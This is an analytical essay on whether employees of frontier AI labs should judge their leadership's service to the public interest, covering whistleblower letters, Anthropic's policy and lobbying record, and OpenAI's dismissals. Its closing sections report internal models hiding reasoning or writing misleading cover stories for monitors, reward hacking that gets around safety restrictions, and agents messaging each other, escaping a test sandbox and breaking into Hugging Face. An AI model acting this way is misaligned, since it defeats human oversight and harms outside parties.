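# Who can judge whether an AI lab's leadership serves the public interest

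## The argument for employees as judges of their own lab

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. At each lab, a small group of executives (the leadership) sets the strategy: how fast to develop, what to release, how much to spend on safety, which customers to take and what to lobby for. While carrying out those choices, other employees learn things about the models and the company that outsiders don't know. Some employees and industry observers conclude that employees therefore have a special responsibility to judge whether leadership is steering the company in the public interest (roughly, towards what is good for everyone its choices affect), and to act on their conclusions. Whether that follows depends on facts about the labs and on a moral claim that people often leave unstated.

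### Who runs a lab, and what they decide

Google DeepMind is a division of Google. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and still has a nonprofit foundation alongside its business. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit, the interests of the people it affects and a stated public benefit. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), that benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

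Anthropic had to disclose who holds the votes in its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. The seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Members of the public who buy shares get no voice in how the company is run, as a columnist pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

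Saunders (2024), in *Principles for the AGI Race*, describes how OpenAI planned to decide on releases when he worked there on controlling systems smarter than people. A Safety Advisory Group would give advice that leadership could override, and the chief executive would be the main decision maker on whether a model was safe enough to deploy. This is one former employee's account of the company's early safety framework, and OpenAI may well decide differently now.

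The choices have become starker. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported, from more than two dozen sources, that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders cannot check how widely staff hold these fears. But Anthropic's point about internal models seems right. Mills notes that unreleased models carried out the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This makes outside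 scrutiny harder, because much of the danger can arise before the public has a product to examine.

At most companies, no one asks whether engineers should judge their executives' risky decisions. AI labs differ first because their own executives have warned about the dangers of AI. In May 2023 more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to The Decoder. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", in an essay covered by SiliconANGLE (2026).

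Anthropic's prospectus also lists catastrophic or existential risk to society among its risk factors. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies list any danger that might later get them sued, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as playing the danger down. But whether or not the executives' estimates are right, a chief executive who thinks the risk is real and carries on is gambling on behalf of people who have no vote in the company and mostly don't know about the gamble. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, chose to write about AI for a law journal's fiftieth anniversary for much the same reason. He wrote that corporate governance affects all of humanity, not just stockholders.

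### The Right to Warn letter

Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues' *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter of 4 June 2024, is the best-known statement of what employees might do about this. Thirteen people signed it, eleven of them current or former employees of OpenAI and two with ties to Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI, Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The other six were anonymous, including all four current OpenAI employees. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. Russell thought it effective "particularly as it's coming from the inside", according to The Drum's *AI researchers with ties to OpenAI and Google speak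 up* (2024).

The signatories write that AI companies have a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can and cannot do, how good their protective measures are, and how likely different kinds of harm are. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society, and the signatories did not trust all of them to volunteer it. The companies also have a motive to withhold it, because they have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", which the signatories believe special corporate structures will not overcome.

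The case for employees rests on the claim in "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" that "so long as there is no effective government oversight", current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies accountable to the public. But broad confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that may be at fault. Ordinary whistleblower law does little to help because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks in question involve nothing illegal.

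The signatories made four requests of the companies:

1. Make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risk, and do not punish such criticism by interfering with money an employee has already earned. (OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements of this kind.)
2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
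3. Support a culture of open criticism in which staff may also go to the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories qualify the fourth. They accept that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try it before going public, and that even then staff should avoid releasing confidential information needlessly.

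Some sympathetic readers were fairly cool toward the letter. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for saying little about what had gone wrong. In the accompanying *New York Times* article, Kokotajlo made only one specific charge, that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The signatories said their agreements forbade them to say more. That is plausible, but it means a well-founded warning and an unfounded one would look much the same to an outsider. The letter is good evidence that some insiders were worried and felt unable to speak, but it gives very little help in deciding whether they were right to worry. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and it created an anonymous hotline for staff.

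Employees have since grown bolder. When an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning of catastrophe, key staff still at the company publicly endorsed his view, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

### The argument in five premises

The signatories asked for freedom to speak. To get from there to a responsibility to judge one's own leadership takes a longer argument, which can be set out like this:

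1. A lab's leadership may depart from the public interest.
2. Insiders, meaning current or recent employees outside the leadership, can see this better than others can.
3. Insiders can affect it.
4. Whoever can see and affect a grave harm has a duty to act.
5. No outside body can yet do the job instead.

If all five hold, insiders ought to judge their leaders and act on the verdict. Only some of this is in the letter.

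The signatories present **Premise 1** in a restrained form, writing about incentives and accusing no executive of bad faith. Other criticism has been blunter. Fortune reported that twelve former OpenAI employees, including Hilton and Kokotajlo, accused the company in a court brief of betraying its founding mission. Employees told Mills in 2026 that they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

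The premise holds even if executives are not greedy. Saunders expects the first AI catastrophe to come from someone who miscalculated the risks or did not believe in them. Competition can also do damage. By July 2026 leaders across the industry were coming to think that progress might soon have to slow, but that no single lab could slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That month 1,324 employees of frontier labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI progress. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. At least some leaders, then, say they share their employees' worry about pace, and the disagreement is over what a worried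 company should do while its rivals carry on.

**Premise 2** goes further than the letter, whose signatories say only that *companies* hold non-public information, not that any given employee does. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* makes the stronger claim that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". Three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote it in October 2026, the week after OpenAI fired them. Their claim may be true of risks in the models, but premise 2 is about leadership. A researcher who has watched a model deceive its monitors has learned something about the model, but may not know what the executives know about the incident or what they mean to do about it.

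For **premise 3**, the signatories say only that employees can hold a company to account by speaking. *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist that Brookings published in early 2025, makes a much bolder case based on the scarcity of skilled workers. An AI technologist had once told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. He wrote that the number had grown since, but that standout researchers still earned $5 million or more a year and losing staff could be fatal to a lab. He called these workers "society's first line of defense and its last". The estimate of 100 is one person's remark, and he acknowledges that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone and that leaders control the budgets.

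**Premise 4**, the moral premise, is not in the letter. A right to warn permits employees to speak but doesn't put them at fault for staying quiet, so the premise needs another source. Saunders comes close to it when he imagines himself as a physicist on the Manhattan Project, watching the bombing of Hiroshima and knowing that he had a small share of the responsibility. But he is describing responsibility for work one has helped to do, which is a different ground for a duty than being well placed to prevent harm.

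The signatories do assert **premise 5** as a condition of their claim about employees, which they say holds as long as there is no effective government oversight. They wrote that in June 2024. Since then, California and New York have passed laws covering frontier developers, and federal officials have shown that they can stop a release. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 because of officials' findings, according to Fortune (2026). If the premise means that no outside body can intervene, it is now false.

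The premise is still open as a claim about whether outsiders can do the job *well*. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* recounts that later in 2026 technology executives promised the White House they would "self-police". Marcus (2026), in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, objects that this leaves release decisions with chief executives who have enormous financial conflicts of interest. New laws would not answer another version of the premise, that governments are too slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a full day to say hello, and the essay for Brookings gives speed as one reason to look to employees. As an executive, Amodei has an interest in the matter, but he could still be right.

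### Who knows, who can act, and who has the right to decide

Even if all five premises are true, the argument has a gap, because it treats three questions as one when they can have different answers: who knows the facts, who has the power to act on them, and who has the right to decide.

Employees who know about a problem may not be the ones with the power to act on it. The engineer who ran the worrying test may be junior and replaceable, while a star researcher whose departure would hurt the company may never have seen the result. Employees may also have the power to force a decision without having the right to make it. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to quit unless he returned, and he did. The board had the legal authority to fire him, but the staff had the leverage to bring him back. As Platformer observed, they also had equity that stood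 to be worth millions under the more commercial company he was building. Their success doesn't show that they were entitled to settle the question for everyone else.

Saunders's first principle for anyone making high-risk decisions about AI is to seek authority that is as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow. Part of his unease at OpenAI was that he saw no defined role for anyone outside the company. Moving the decision from the chief executive to a few hundred engineers would do little to address that, since nobody outside chose the engineers either. One reader of his post worried that a very broad base of authority tends towards confusion and the lowest common denominator. Another would have emphasized transparency, arguing that a well-informed public has its own ways of preventing the worst outcomes. Both replies leave room for employees to supply facts, but neither gives them the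 final decision.

The requests made by the signatories of 2024 suggest that they also saw themselves as witnesses. Their second and third requests would open channels to boards, regulators, independent experts and the public, who would then do the judging. Representative Greg Casar also treated employees as witnesses after the reports of November 2026, when he said that the American people deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm, as IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reported.

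However, employees cannot just supply facts and leave all judgement to others. Somebody has to decide which of many odd test results are worth reporting, and usually only an insider can. The fourth request depends even more on employees' judgement. It would protect employees who publish confidential information once other processes "have failed", but the signatories name nobody to rule on whether they have. In practice the employee would have to decide, perhaps alone, and before anyone with a better claim to decide had heard about the problem.

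## What it means to steer a lab in the public interest

An employee who thinks leadership has failed the public must have some idea of what serving the public would have involved. Political philosophers have long disagreed about that. In books published between 1965 and 1970, Brian Barry, Richard Flathman and Virginia Held each tried to work out what people mean when they call a policy "in the public interest", and whether the phrase means anything. Three accounts from that debate can lead to different judgments of the same lab.

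### Three accounts of the public interest

The *aggregate account* adds up the interests of individuals, so a policy is in the public interest if it does more good than harm in total, no matter who benefits or is harmed. In *The Public Interest and Individual Interests* (1970), Held calls these "preponderance" theories and includes Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism among them. A transport ministry reasons this way when it compares the time a new road would save with the cost of building it and the noise for people living nearby. A large enough benefit can outweigh a grave harm to a few people. Including people who have not been born yet can also reverse the result.

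Barry's *Political Argument* (1965) gives the *shared-interest account*. Barry counts only the interests that people share as members of the public, not those they have because they own a business or belong to a profession. A factory owner may gain overall from weak pollution rules, but he breathes the same air as everyone else, so clean air is in the public interest even though it costs him money. Barry also holds that a policy is in people's interest only relative to some other policy, so two people who seem to disagree may just have different alternatives in mind.

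On the *procedural account*, the public interest is whatever a fair public procedure would endorse. Flathman comes close to this view in *The Public Interest* (1966). He treats the phrase as a way of commending a policy, which obliges the speaker to give reasons that would apply equally to anyone in the same position. This emphasis on giving and testing reasons raises the question of who takes part. The procedure may be real, such as a vote in a legislature, or imagined, with everyone affected being well informed and having an equal say. Lobbyists can corrupt a real procedure, and a chief executive can always claim to know the result of an imagined one.

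### Good intentions, missions and safety

Executives can mean well and still fail on all three accounts. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it" when they warn about AI. He also quoted a critic, Liron Shapira, who agreed that the company's employees were genuinely worried but thought this made matters worse, because a worried company that builds AI makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build it.

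Leaders can also stay faithful to a company's mission and harm the public, if the mission is a bad one or if only the company gets to interpret it. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI. Someone who thinks that nobody should be developing it yet won't be reassured to hear that Anthropic has stuck to its purpose. (The legal duty of its directors to balance that purpose against profit is a separate matter.)

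Safety is only part of the public interest, especially if safety means only preventing catastrophes. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, thinks that Anthropic has concentrated on possible future disasters at the expense of addressing harm from current systems. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* mentions fraud, malware and the theft of Mexican government data among the misuses of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A lab could also keep its models fully under control and still use them to gain power that nobody voted to give it.

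### A lab that races because its rivals would be worse

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the technology his company builds could be disastrous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that if companies like his held back, people would lose the benefits or authoritarian governments would end up with the technology, but that rushing would be reckless. Anthropic's middle way is to succeed commercially while making safety something that companies compete on, which he calls a race to the top. The company made part of this case in 2023, when it told Vox, in *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, that it could not lead on safety through theory alone and had to build advanced models.

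On the aggregate account, this can be justified only if the lab really is more careful than its rivals, is likely enough to lead, and doesn't speed up the others too much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that if the careful lab stays out, its rivals will build the technology with a 20% chance of catastrophe. If it joins, every lab has less time for safety work, so the chance rises to 24% if a rival gets there first but falls to 12% if the careful lab does. Joining then lowers the total risk only if the careful lab has more than a one in three chance of getting there first. If the extra competition raises the two figures to 30% and 15%, it needs more than a two in three chance. Leaders are poorly placed to judge whether their own lab is more careful, since five labs could each race because they think they are the most careful, and at least four would be mistaken.

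A lab might also make its rivals more careful without winning. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Mowshowitz, quotes an example Amodei gives from recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but thinks Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He adds that a lab could set a good example from second place. This last point seems to me the strongest objection to the aggregate case, because the benefits Amodei describes come from being a respected employer and only partly from being in the lead.

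Under the shared-interest account, the verdict depends more on what joining the race is compared with. People everywhere have an interest in surviving and in not living under a company they cannot remove from power. Joining the race may serve those interests better than leaving it to reckless rivals, but worse than an enforced slowdown for every lab. No lab can impose that slowdown alone, but each can lobby for or against it, so this account requires judging a racing lab by its political activity as well as its models. People in China are also part of the affected public, which complicates the argument about authoritarian powers. They may share an interest in their government not gaining such a tool, but not in an American company's lead for its own sake.

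On the procedural account, lowering the risk is not enough. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, defends a strict version in *Anthropic delenda est*. She calls it evil for anyone to attempt superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and the public has had a say and consented. A lab could reply that elected officials have given it permission. President Trump dismissed calls to slow down as "negative forces", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. But Congress, heavily lobbied by the industry, had passed no federal AI law, and people outside the United States had no vote. Whether the officials' permission amounts to public consent depends on what voters and legislators knew about the risks and how much the labs shaped the decision.

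Amodei still rejects a halt. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he wrote in November 2026 that stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. An aggregate thinker who trusts Anthropic's judgement might accept that promise, but Elmore could not, because the company alone would decide when that condition had been met.

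### Signs of how leaders steer

Outsiders can look at conduct, though most conduct has more than one explanation. They cannot know what an executive is thinking or what would have happened without Anthropic.

| Sign | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping commitments when they are costly | Leaders will accept a loss for something they said mattered | Whether the commitment was wise, or whether leaders had any choice |
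| Candour about risks and mistakes | Whether other people have the facts they need to judge | Whether leaders act on the risks they disclose |
| Private lobbying compared with public statements | Which rules leaders will settle for when few people are watching | Whether a draft is their ideal, a compromise or an opening bid |
| Money, staff and computing power for safety | How much growth leaders will give up | Whether the work succeeds, or mostly improves the product |
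| Treatment of dissent | Whether bad news can travel upwards and outwards | Whether the dissenters were right |

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The first version, published in 2023, set out levels of capability and the protections each level would require. According to the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the framework "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind.

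Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February without that commitment. Anthropic would consider a delay if it was in the lead and judged that going ahead would materially raise the risk of catastrophe, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). Anthropic also promised public risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and safety efforts at least as good as its competitors'.

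The company's main reason was that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections could set the pace. It also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research organisation, supports him on one point, which is that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. But Anthropic turned some demanding future requirements, including the high security standard RAND Security Level 4, into recommendations for the whole industry.

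This is a respectable argument on the aggregate account, since a pause that only hands the lead to a careless rival could make everyone less safe. But Anthropic also had rivals in 2023. The pledge was valuable because it would bind the company when competition made pausing painful, and the company dropped it citing competition.

According to a post titled *responsible scaling policy v3*, Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its scaling policy meant "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. This is one man's recollection, but if it is accurate, many employees were wrong about how binding their company's best-known promise was, either because they had misread it or because they were repeating what leadership had led them to believe.

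Anthropic does better on candour, because it announced the rewrite on the day it took effect and gave its reasons. But outsiders could still easily miss how much had changed. In September, the company pointed to the policy when it defended its safety record after a researcher's resignation. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* described the policy as setting out when to slow development. The new version does so only in a limited sense, because Anthropic decides whether the conditions apply.

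The company then slowed down anyway. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, he said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days after training a new model before using it to research the next one's capabilities. Reports differ on how many staff have moved from capabilities teams to alignment and safety. La Nación reported that more than 100 people had already moved, while Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported that dozens had moved, with more than 100 still to move.

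This is better evidence of good steering than any pledge, because the company gave something up when nobody had forced it to. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how much it gave up. Anthropic's own wait of 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to impose on every frontier lab. That fits his argument that one lab cannot go far alone. But he also calls the measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, and leadership can end them whenever it likes.

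### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

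The override surprised people who knew Anthropic's record. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the company had lobbied members of Congress to vote against a bill that would stop states from regulating AI. Amodei argued the same thing in public, warning in an op-ed that a ten-year moratorium would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop" (quoted in Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*). So the company's private lobbying in 2025 matched its public statements, even though this angered the White House. In June 2026 it still held that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Whether the October draft broke with that position depends on whether the draft counts as a strong federal law.

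Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill, and might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, pointed out that court orders under the bill would expire after 45 days. He also doubted whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would count as imminent.

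Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more favorable. In comments Mowshowitz collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called the bill pretty reasonable and more than other labs had offered. It was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns but better on auditors' access to information. Bullock also gave a safety-minded reason for the weakness, that a president who disliked a lab could abuse strong shutdown powers. Anthropic had reason to fear this because the Pentagon had banned it in February and the government had made it suspend its best models in June. Wiblin accepted the concern but thought the draft addressed it poorly, since Anthropic could have left the power with the states or let state attorneys general go to the same court.

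Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, gave the fullest defence of Anthropic's draft bill in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that lawmakers had asked to see the company's existing proposals as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He said the damage threshold came from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider it. He thought courts should apply a meaningful standard before halting a model, but "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also noted that the draft let a court stop a lab from using a dangerous model internally, which even Mowshowitz called a big improvement.

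Cimino promised to rewrite the section on state law so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a lab can shut down its models. He said that Anthropic was working on stricter incident reporting and on ways to stop labs from shopping around for lenient evaluators. Wiblin objected that none of this would clearly let a state halt a model itself. By 30 November Amodei's position had moved further, at least in public. According to Diario TI, he proposed that federal law be a minimum that states could exceed, and that regulators be able to block the training or internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk.

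The evidence better supports the cautious reading that the leak showed what Anthropic was willing to settle for, not what it really wanted. Lobbyists often draft with a particular Congress in mind, and the company had supported tougher ideas elsewhere. But a bill that made it hard for anyone to stop a frontier lab would have protected Anthropic, like other frontier labs, from the government, and the public doesn't share that interest. The company also had growing means to press its case. It spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Procedurally, the most troubling part is Wiblin's complaint that the private approach made it very hard for insiders or outsiders to object. Once they could, the company agreed to changes within days.

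### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories charge that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems) "yet races to build it first". They say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and the public, but has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that benefit it. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

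At least 80 people signed, according to The National. They included the economist Oliver Hart, the moral philosophers Jeff McMahan and Peter Railton, and Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI researcher. The physicist Max Tegmark, who wants development to slow, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who wants it to go faster. A single faction's agenda is therefore unlikely to explain the criticism. But such a varied group could hardly agree on what Anthropic should do instead, and it made no concrete request of investors.

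The charge about racing has support in Anthropic's own documents. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reported that the company's prospectus described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude can help build the next, and presented this as a possible competitive advantage. In September Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". A company can consistently warn of a danger and work on it if it thinks its rivals would handle it worse, but it is harder to reconcile "if at all" with promoting that work to shareholders.

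"Quietly" is an unfair description of the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced, but it fits the draft bill much better. Anthropic's lobbying record is also more mixed than the signatories suggest. Exame reports that the company sought changes to SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally support it. In 2025 Anthropic openly backed SB 53, a California law on transparency about safety practices. The Center for AI Safety replies that the company supports rules it can already meet and resists those that would limit its plans. One could test this claim by looking for a rule that Anthropic supported and then had to change its plans to obey.

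The conclusion that Anthropic is unsafe goes beyond the evidence. The signatories did not test any models or compare Anthropic's safeguards with those of other labs, and Anthropic says its safeguards are among the strongest in the industry. Some signatories also have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor, and Mary Rasenberger leads the Authors Guild, which is in disputes over the use of books to train AI. But Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that some organisations agreed in private but would not sign for fear of losing relationships or funding. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many informed people share the view.

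### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

OpenAI's conduct in the same autumn is similarly hard to interpret. It had shown some restraint by shelving the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but in October it fired the safety researchers Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Wiblin recounts that all three learned of it in separate meetings at the same hour and that, by their account, each heard a different and rather weak reason. OpenAI later referred to a larger breach of trust without saying exactly what it was. Wall Street Journal reporting suggested that the firings came out of a leak investigation.

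Wiblin thought the original reasons were probably pretexts. That is a fair suspicion, and the timing of the meetings suggests a single decision. But even if he was right, the company may not have been punishing dissent, since many employers would dismiss staff who leaked trade secrets, whatever their views on safety. If the three had instead passed on evidence of danger, or had leaked nothing, the dismissals would look like the retaliation that the signatories of the 2024 letter feared. By contrast, the public support that Anthropic staff gave their departing colleague in September is a good sign about what employees there felt able to say, though it is little evidence of how either company treats objections raised only internally.

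## What employees can see and what is kept from them

Somebody at OpenAI knows why the company dismissed the three safety researchers, but most employees probably don't. Premise 2 of the argument for employees is that insiders can tell better than outsiders whether leadership is departing from the public interest, but insiders know very different things. A researcher who tests models, an engineer who keeps the computing clusters running and a lobbyist in Washington each work with facts that the other two may never see.

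### Employees and corporate fraud

The best general evidence that employees notice what outsiders miss comes from other industries. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits and removed those that looked frivolous, which left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. They then read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the fraud.

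The company's own governance exposed the fraud in about 30% of the cases, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152 cases, more than any other group, according to a 2009 draft of the study. The press and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, 7%.

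This supports premise 2. Employees exposed more fraud than either auditors or the Commission, even though people expect those two to find it and the employees were doing other jobs. Dyck and colleagues think this is because employees come across evidence in their normal work, while outsiders have to search for it. The true share exposed by employees may be higher than 17%, since a case is counted under the press when an employee secretly tips off a journalist.

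Inside information made someone about 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud, but this effect disappeared once the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements. With that weighting, the press accounted for almost a quarter of the exposures. Outsiders seem to find ways to get the information when a case is big enough. This may not be true of AI labs, because a reporter can go through a company's published accounts but can't examine a model that exists only on the company's servers.

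Employees also know about much more than they report. Few frauds can happen without several employees knowing, as Dyck and colleagues point out, so in most of these cases some of them must have kept quiet, and they had good reason to. More than a third of the employees who came forward hid their names, and 82% of those whose names came out were fired, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed. Employees exposed a larger share of frauds where they could be paid for reporting them. In healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30% of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, against 14% in other industries. Silence from a lab's staff is therefore weak evidence that they have seen nothing wrong.

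Fraud is also easier to recognise than poor leadership. An accountant who finds invented revenue knows something is wrong. But when an engineer learns that a release date has been moved earlier, the decision may be reckless, or testing may have gone well without the engineer knowing.

### Unreleased models and test results

Employees probably have their largest advantage over outsiders in what they know about models that no outsider can use. Those who train, test and monitor the models have this knowledge, and some of them were sources for the November 2026 report by Mills. Researchers have long monitored models partly by having them write out their reasoning step by step, so that dangerous plans would show. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

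Mills also describes a problem with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for passing tests. As models become more capable, they get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety restrictions. A customer who has used only the released models would have little chance of discovering how far this has gone in the newer ones.

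AI companies have also been giving outsiders less information, which makes outsiders more dependent on employees. Axios' *We've been warned* (2026) cites a fall from 58 to 40 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose about their models.

Mills's sources had seen the evidence and still disagreed about whether the control problem could be fixed. The public already knew roughly what worried them. Anthropic's alignment lead had written on X in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Outsiders could also see some of what the unreleased models could do, because an Anthropic mathematician had used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

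The sources added valuable detail about how the models evade monitoring, but an outsider also needs to know how often this happens, in which tests and with what safeguards switched on. A model that hides its reasoning once in ten thousand runs calls for a different response from one that does so once in ten. The researchers who ran the tests may well know the rate, but colleagues who only heard about the result probably don't.

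Some models are also off limits to most staff. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI wrote that only "a small number of OpenAI personnel" used the research model that did most of the damage in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Most employees therefore had no direct experience of that model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack began during tests of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI ran the models as agents, meaning that they could use tools and work through long tasks by themselves, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The agents got out through flaws in a service that supplied them with software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find material that would help them with the tests. OpenAI gave the order of events in its technical report on the incident:

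| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI notices agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The package service fails; staff discover that it has been compromised and make repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
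| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
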